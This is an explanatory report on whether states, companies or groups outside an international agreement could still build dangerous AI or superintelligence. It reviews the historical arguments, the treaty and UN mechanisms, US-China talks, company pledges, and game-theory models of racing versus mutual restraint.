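# Could developers outside an international agreement build dangerous AI anyway?

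## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that lets computers do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or research. As AI has grown more capable, many people have called for international limits on the most powerful systems. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other citizens signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants development halted.

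Every proposal for an international agreement to restrict dangerous AI faces the objection that it would restrain only those who join and comply. A government that stays out, or a company that cheats, can still build the forbidden system, leaving those who kept the rules no safer despite what they gave up. An "outsider" here means any state, company or group that the agreement does not bind, or that is bound but does not comply.

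### The argument in premises

Written out, the worry has four premises.

1. At some point it becomes feasible to build AI systems so dangerous that governments would want to forbid them.
2. Building such a system brings an advantage in money, military power or standing, or at least the builder expects one.
3. Some actors will not accept the rules, or will accept them and break them.
4. A single unsafe system, wherever it runs, could harm everyone.

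The conclusion is that rules without enforcement restrain only the careful, who then suffer the harm anyway.

The conclusion also requires that the actors who refuse be able to build dangerous AI. Almost every treaty has holdouts, but most of them could not train a leading AI system. Suppose that each capable actor has a 5% chance of defecting over some period, independently of the rest. With three capable actors, the chance that at least one defects is about 14%. With twenty it is about 64%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. Independence is unrealistic, since rivals watch each other, but the risk still grows as more actors become capable, even if none of them becomes more likely to defect.

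The worry also depends more than it seems to on the claim that a single system could harm everyone. Scher and colleagues list many dangers of advanced AI, among them economic upheaval, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons. For mass unemployment or surveillance, a rule provides most of its benefit even if only most countries keep it. One outsider can undo that benefit only if one system is enough to harm everyone, and the clearest such case is an AI able to disempower humanity permanently, whoever built it. How likely that is remains a matter of judgment, and the history of past treaties has no bearing on it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

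The expected advantage is easier to document. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous" for the United States and its allies. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared a nation with AI facing one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic sells the technology and was pressing for tighter controls on China, so it had an interest in making these claims. They are still relevant evidence, because the premise is only that builders expect the advantage. Builders can expect it and still want restraint. Amodei, for example, asks for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies aircraft in the United States.

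That leaves the premise about refusal. People who call agreements futile usually also assume, without saying so, that nobody could find the outsider and stop it in time. Both claims can be tested against evidence about who would break such a rule and why, what it takes to build dangerous AI, whether others would notice, and what they could do then.

### Vinge's claim and Joy's answer

The best-known statement of the worry is Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first presented the paper at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted machines of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. In his view, each advance in automation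 brings an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage so compelling that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

Vinge thought being first mattered because of an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. In the 1960s, Good pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better at it than any human could design a still better machine, which could do the same, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". If Good was right, the first developer to build such a machine determines the outcome for everyone, and a ban that even one developer evades may be little better than no ban.

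Vinge spent only a few lines on the claim and gave no examples. He treated a ban as a declaration, with no inspectors, sanctions or control of supplies to enforce it. He applied similar reasoning to the machines themselves, arguing that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestrained rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He was less certain that such machines could be built than his famous line suggests. He noted that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, the hardware of his day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress could stall before anything "woke up".

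Seven years later Bill Joy, cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started from much the same fear and drew the opposite conclusion. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in Wired (2000), dealt with genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). Joy considered defensive shields and escape into space and rejected both. He wrote that the "only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons take enormous effort to create, but others can then copy them easily, so a country that invents them is arming its future enemies. The treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons embodied the same choice.

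Joy recognized the problem of outsiders and proposed to address it through verification, the methods by which parties check that others keep an agreement. He thought this was hard but solvable, and he offered a useful rule that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were the easy case by that measure, because military and civilian uses were reasonably distinct and radioactivity made the work detectable. The newer technologies had commercial uses everywhere, and ideas can be copied freely and, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined. Checks would therefore have to cover computer networks as well as physical sites, which would mean giving up some privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists would have to blow the whistle on their own employers. Most of what Joy wrote about verification explains why it would be hard. He based his optimism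 on the weapons treaties, but he did not show that they had caught anyone breaking the rules.

### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. Abandoning broad fields would also drive them "underground", where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Vinge had argued that a ban changes who gets there first, and Kurzweil added that the winner would be worse, because the more responsible developers would obey the ban.

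Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that nuclear weapons technology had spread even though it was terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He asked how anyone could then stop "all companies, all governments, all hidden groups". He thought coercion would only turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

Kurzweil did, however, favour a "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on artificial devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, supported by regulators and police surveillance. He disagreed with Joy about how broad a ban could be. He argued that it was hopeless to forbid nanotechnology as a whole, because it grew out of a general trend towards smaller machines and because countless projects with different aims were pursuing it.

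How serious the worry is therefore depends largely on whether dangerous AI is more like a broad field or one narrow item within it. Scher and colleagues present their ban as narrow, since it would leave existing AI applications alone and forbid only large-scale training and certain research. A critic can fairly answer that the same methods produce both the forbidden systems and the profitable ones. But Kurzweil's argument is weaker if the builders are few and need scarce equipment, and in 2000 neither he nor Joy could say whether that would be the case.

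### De Garis and the "artificial brain"

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who built brain-like machines himself, expected the dispute over whether to build godlike machines to end in war. His 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, divided humanity into "Cosmists", who want to build such machines, "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it, and "Cyborgs", who want to become such machines themselves. He predicted that the conflict would kill billions late in this century. He also expected that a ban would send committed builders underground or into countries without one.

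De Garis's figure for the dead comes from extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is no basis for a forecast. His account of the pressures to build intelligent machines is more sober and close to Vinge's. He argues that few governments will want to stop the industry once it is the world's largest, and that the defence ministries of the United States and China cannot let each other get ahead. He felt these pressures himself. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) wrote that the rise of these machines was "probably" inevitable, and he opposed stopping the work immediately because it would be too useful for some thirty years.

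He used "artificial brain" to mean an electronic network of simple units that loosely imitate nerve cells. The one he was designing in Brussels was to have nearly 100 million units, compared with roughly 100 billion nerve cells in a human brain. He planned to evolve its circuits by varying them, testing them and keeping the best, and he expected brain science to supply the overall design. Today's leading AI systems are also artificial neural networks, but their developers trained very large networks on very large amounts of data without waiting for an explanation of how the brain works. His "artilect", short for artificial intellect, corresponds roughly to superintelligence.

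### What there is to build

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and combine the input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. An automated process called training sets them. It runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

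Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than sixteen H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is a specialised AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

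These limits are consistent with each other. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so sixteen of them running half the time would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes thousands of these chips.

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None is yet superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, so the point at which superintelligence "becomes feasible" is still in the future,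 and a handful of companies would reach it first.

Those companies now make a version of the argument themselves. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it then cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for industry-wide limits, so that careful developers need not fall behind. Anthropic has delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.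 They share Vinge's premise and conclude from it that the ban must cover everyone.

### Four kinds of outsider

"Someone else" can mean very different actors. One is a non-party, a state that has not joined the treaty. The treaty does not bind it, so it can build openly. A UN General Assembly resolution would change little, since most are only recommendations. A non-party's resources could range from a superpower's to almost none. If the United States or China stayed out, the agreement would lack one of the two countries where most frontier AI development takes place. A smaller non-party has money and territory but would probably have to buy its chips abroad, so Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

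A party that signs the treaty and then cheats must hide its work. It may also have more money than any developer outside the treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will spend billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on defeating verification. Keeping a project secret takes time and talent as well as money. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who merely suspect a rival of running a covert project may be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

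Another possible developer is a company in a country that does not enforce the rules, whether or not that country has signed the agreement. It has investors, engineers and commercial data centres, and does not need to hide from its own government. Companies, not states, currently build the strongest models, so such a firm could start close to the frontier. Its weakness is that it depends on foreign chips and, usually, foreign customers.

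A non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation or a circle of determined enthusiasts, has the fewest resources. A wealthy one could buy sixteen chips for half a million dollars, but running them continuously for four years would provide only a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1. With present methods, the terrorists Kurzweil feared would have to obtain the weights of a model that someone else had trained.

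## What have governments agreed about AI, and does any of it bind them?

Governments have passed resolutions on AI, opened a treaty for signature, held summits and collected promises from companies. Very little of this binds anyone, and some of the weakest texts passed almost unanimously. Whether a text is binding depends on what kind of document it is and who consented to it.

### Where legal force comes from

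A government usually joins a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it. Ratification is the formal act of consent and often needs a vote in parliament. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. So if ninety countries banned large training runs by treaty and another country stayed out, a company could carry out such a run there without it or the government breaking the treaty. The ninety could still refuse to sell chips to that country.

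Customary law is the main exception, though no custom limits AI development. When nearly all states follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty, as with the ban on torture, the duty binds even states that signed no treaty. But custom usually takes years to form, and a state that persistently objects during that time can exempt itself.

The Charter of the United Nations is a treaty joined by 193 states. It gives the UN's two main political bodies very different powers. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, but on most subjects the Assembly can only make recommendations. Its decisions are legally binding mainly in the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and appointments. Even a unanimous Assembly resolution calling for a halt to training large models would not legally require any member to stop.

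The UN Security Council has only fifteen members, but it can make decisions that bind all UN members and override their other international obligations. To do so, it must first find a threat to peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any such decision.

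### A resolution that binds everyone

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is the best example of how this power could be used to deal with outsiders. The Council feared that terrorists would get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the existing treaties dealt mostly with states. It unanimously decided that all states must refuse any support to "non-State actors" seeking such weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid those actors to make, hold or use the weapons, and must control the relevant materials through accounting, physical security, border checks and export controls.

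The legal force of each provision depends on the verb the Council chose. It wrote that it "decides that all States shall" carry out these duties, but it only "calls upon" states to strengthen the weapons treaties.

The definition of a non-State actor is broad, covering any person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes a company that ships chemical weapons without a permit as well as a terrorist cell. The Council also finished in months what a treaty conference might have taken years to do.

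That speed worried some governments. India objected to the Security Council's fifteen members making law for all other states, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". India had a point, since the Council had laid down general rules like these only once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pakistan feared that someone would read Resolution 1540 as permission to use force. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. The resolution is therefore binding but has no automatic penalty, and a committee collects reports from states on what they have done to comply.

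If the Council adopted an AI version and ordered all states to forbid unlicensed training runs above some size, even a small country that had refused to join any AI treaty would be bound, and a lax government would have to police its own companies. But a project that a government had authorised would not count as a non-State actor, so the Council would have to restrict states directly, which is a much bigger request. The United States and China could each veto such a restriction, so the Council is a more promising way to deal with minor outsiders than with those two countries, for which it is poorly suited.

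The Council has not tried this, though it has debated AI. On 24 November 2026, during its discussion of rapid technological change and conflict, the president of the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, asked that all weapons remain under human control. An earlier debate, in September, showed how much the main powers disagree. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, a Russian report, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly.

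### Four General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, and it passed without a vote. The American representative said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution deals with civilian AI and promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and wider access to them. It "encourages" states to develop and support their own approaches to regulation, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. A government could ignore the whole text without violating any obligation. The same is true of a Chinese resolution from July 2024 on helping poorer countries gain access to AI,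 which 140 countries supported, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the opportunities and risks of AI in an annual report, and a "global dialogue", where governments discuss AI policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that members agreed to both by consensus, and that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed this as proof that the UN was still relevant. The resolution gave work to the UN but required none of states, and the panel has no power to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data.

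In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, which should have been a formality. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert, and more than seventy members did not vote. The United States objected that the panel and the dialogue are a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP reported that the same delegation said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence.

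The vote appointed forty people to three-year posts and imposed no duty on the United States or anyone else, so the United States was objecting to where such bodies might lead. After a change of president, it had gone in under two years from leading the first resolution to being one of two states that voted against the panel's members. That reversal makes an agreement less likely soon, but it also suggests that the American position could change again.

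The fourth vote split the membership much more evenly. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee, in which all members discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, lists the draft's main points: no small group of countries and companies should monopolize AI, developing countries should have broader access, and the resolution does not apply to military uses. The draft also supports the new panel and dialogue and affirms the UN's central role. Russian diplomats supplied most of the public account of the debate, including the claim that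 Western states were looking for pretexts to delay, so the available information about the opponents' reasons comes mainly from those diplomats.

The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026. The same states vote there as in the committee, so it will probably pass. Even then it would be a nonbinding recommendation, mainly to spread AI more widely.

Many governments want the UN to lead on AI because they fear being left behind, a motive that is easy to miss when counting votes "for AI governance". The Group of 77, the UN's large bloc of developing countries, asked in February for frameworks that guarantee its members "fair inclusion", and China urged the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Governments with this fear could well see a cap on training as a way to keep them behind, so a treaty that restricts chips would have to offer them something in return.

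### The conference on autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to negotiating a binding limit on a kind of AI in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties restrict particular weapons by adding protocols, each in effect a small treaty, and they adopted the latest one in 2003. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

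Pressure for a new treaty had been growing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 29 October the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law, and he plainly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, but his accounts are the most detailed on record.

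There were two proposed timetables before the parties met in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol in 2027, after 25 days of negotiation. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of two years and a draft by 2028.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's (2026) *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. By midweek 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count didn't matter much, because the supporters needed every party to agree.

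In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces almost word by word how the proposed mandate was then weakened. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody could quite explain. The supporters then gave up "protocol", and at about two on Saturday morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

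Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has until 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding text was "still open". But the parties will again have to agree by consensus, so a state that said no in 2026 could block a binding text in 2028.

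Accounts differ on who was opposed. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian, puts China and Iran among the states willing to accept a new protocol. It also describes European and NATO members as supportive or willing, yet lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, along with Japan and South Korea, among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some of them may have changed position during the week. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept, while Russia was deliberately obstructive.

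Supporters can now leave the forum and negotiate their own treaty without needing consensus. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions did this and had a treaty in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Leaving would free supporters from the veto, but the states that use the veto would not be parties to the new treaty.

The episode is better evidence of whether governments would be willing to restrict frontier AI than of whether a restriction would work. Even the strongest protocol on offer would have restricted weapons, not the training of models. Autonomous weapons are also much harder to contain than frontier models, because some are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even make, according to Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Mother Jones. But the military powers resisted a rule meant mainly to keep a human in control of killing,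 which most of the world supports. They would presumably resist a rule against something they consider more valuable at least as strongly, unless they came to fear the thing itself.

### The one treaty on AI

One AI treaty exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. China and Russia have not signed.

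Parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess whether particular uses need a ban or a moratorium, though each party judges this for itself. The exemptions remove most of what matters here:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
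- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies not working on behalf of the state, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states, to enter into force, and at the end of 2025 it had fewer than five. Its entry into force would change little for frontier developers, because the convention largely exempts research and development, which includes training a huge model that has not yet been released. It does not apply to military projects at all.

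### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any United Nations vote. The two countries have made a start, mostly orally. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Donald Trump signed an order the same month telling federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

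Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

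In Geneva that same week, American delegates mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control while declining to accept a binding treaty on it. This can be read cynically, or more generously as a sign that the United States will discuss limits with the one rival whose restraint it needs, but not in a forum of 128 states. An incident channel would be useful under either reading, since governments that intend to check on each other later need some way to talk first. But neither government has published a commitment to refrain from building anything, and it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken a spoken understanding when its terms are unclear.

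### What the companies have promised

Companies have made more specific written promises than governments have. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the closest any international text comes to a promise not to build. However, each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has crossed it. The promise is also voluntary and covers only the companies that made it.

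The latest pledge commits companies to less. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. James Görgen, a commentator critical of the industry, writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that it encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their systems, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said is the company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not name any.

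The phrase "morally binding" correctly implies that the pledge is not legally binding, so for now a signatory who abandons it risks embarrassment rather than legal penalties. The signatories Görgen lists all run American companies, so the pledge does not cover Chinese developers. He also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July, for launch by early 2027. If it works, it could produce technical rules that governments later adopt.

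### Is building a frontier model illegal anywhere?

No international rule in force prohibits governments or companies in any country from training a frontier model of any size, or even from building superintelligence. Existing law does restrict some uses of AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits its parties from developing biological weapons by any means, including with AI.

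The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding cross-border rule. It applies directly as law in 27 countries, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The Act's duties apply only to models that a company places on the European market, so the Act does not stop a developer elsewhere from training any model it likes and keeping it for internal use.

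In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not done so. Private groups wrote the existing drafts of a ban on superintelligence.

None of the General Assembly votes was about limiting what anyone may build, so they don't show that states have rejected such a ban. A government can oppose a UN panel, or want more access to AI for its own citizens, and still fear a machine that nobody can control. But the United States currently refuses to give any international body authority over AI. If other countries agreed on a binding treaty tomorrow, the United States would probably be the first outsider, and it is the country best able to build what the treaty would forbid.

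## Why would anyone break a rule meant to protect everyone?

An AI that nobody can control would harm everyone, including the country that built it. A government that accepts this may still find it rational to break a ban or stay out of one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is true. The numbers in game theory examples are arbitrary, so the important result is how a government's best choice changes as the numbers vary.

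### One gamble, two games

Suppose living under a working agreement is worth 3 to a country, while building superintelligence alone is worth 10 if it goes well and minus 100 if it ends in disaster. If the country puts the chance of disaster at p, building is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, or 10 − 110p. That is more than 3 only if p is below 7/110, or about 6%. A government would therefore build if it believed the chance of disaster was 5%, but not if it believed the chance was 7%.

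A rival complicates this. Suppose that watching the rival succeed is worth minus 10, that if both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and that whoever finishes first settles the outcome for both. The tables give the payoff to one country, and its rival faces the same numbers. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −10.9 |
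| **Build** | 8.9 | −1 |

Building is better in both columns, so both countries build and get −1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A promise to hold back doesn't change the outcome unless a country that breaks it is punished.

Now raise the chance of disaster to 10% and leave everything else alone:

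| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | −19 |
| **Build** | −1 | −10 |

Each country's best reply is now to copy its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each chase a hare instead if they expect the others to leave. It has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both build. Both countries prefer the first, and neither would start building if it were sure the other would hold back, but each will build if it doubts that.

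The more likely a country thinks disaster is, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, a country that puts the chance of disaster at 7%, just above the line, should hold back if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will. At 10% it needs to be at least 69% sure, and at 20% only 35%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model and correctly points out that the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The 6% line comes from comparing building alone with mutual restraint, and the country making the choice doesn't lose the race in either case. But the fear of losing does raise how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the rival's victory counts as a loss of 50 instead of 10, a country facing a 10% chance of disaster has to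 be 87% sure, up from 69%.

### Is restraint rational for Washington and Beijing?

In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argued that states can constrain such development in ways that others can verify. The case for mutual restraint depends on both claims, because in a stag hunt restraint is rational only for a country that trusts its rival to hold back too.

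People who want to race to build superintelligence believe it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be ruinous for its builder. And the few people in charge of it would gain as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, which democracies in particular should fear. The paper concludes that a state that cares above all about its own survival would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

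They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still be enough, but the payoffs in their example favor that conclusion. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, mutual racing 1, cheating alone 2, and holding back alone 0. A country with those payoffs should hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 12% likely to do the same. If cheating alone were worth almost as much as mutual restraint, the country would need to be nearly certain that its rival would hold back. The quality of verification needed therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments think the technology is.

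Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. They take no side on how dangerous AGI is. In their model, one of the two countries is certain to build it, and each chooses only whether to hurry at the expense of safety. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B. If either country hurries, both lose c. If only one hurries, the careful country still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game much like the stag hunt when it is smaller. For example, if the careful country would still win 30% of the time and A − B is 50, the game is a prisoner's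 dilemma when c is below 10 and a coordination game when c is above 10.

Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if both governments think disaster is fairly likely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the risk at 10% or more, above the 6% threshold, yet both run companies that are building AI. Perhaps they value success more than the example assumes, or expect others to build AI regardless, which would be the bad outcome of a stag hunt. Donald Trump talks as if the main danger were losing. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins".

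*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, the prize for winning is limited, because the winner could not simply dictate to a rival that can still destroy its cities. Halving the prize in the example from 10 to 5 lowers the line from about 6% to about 2%, so playing down the prize encourages restraint as much as playing up the danger.

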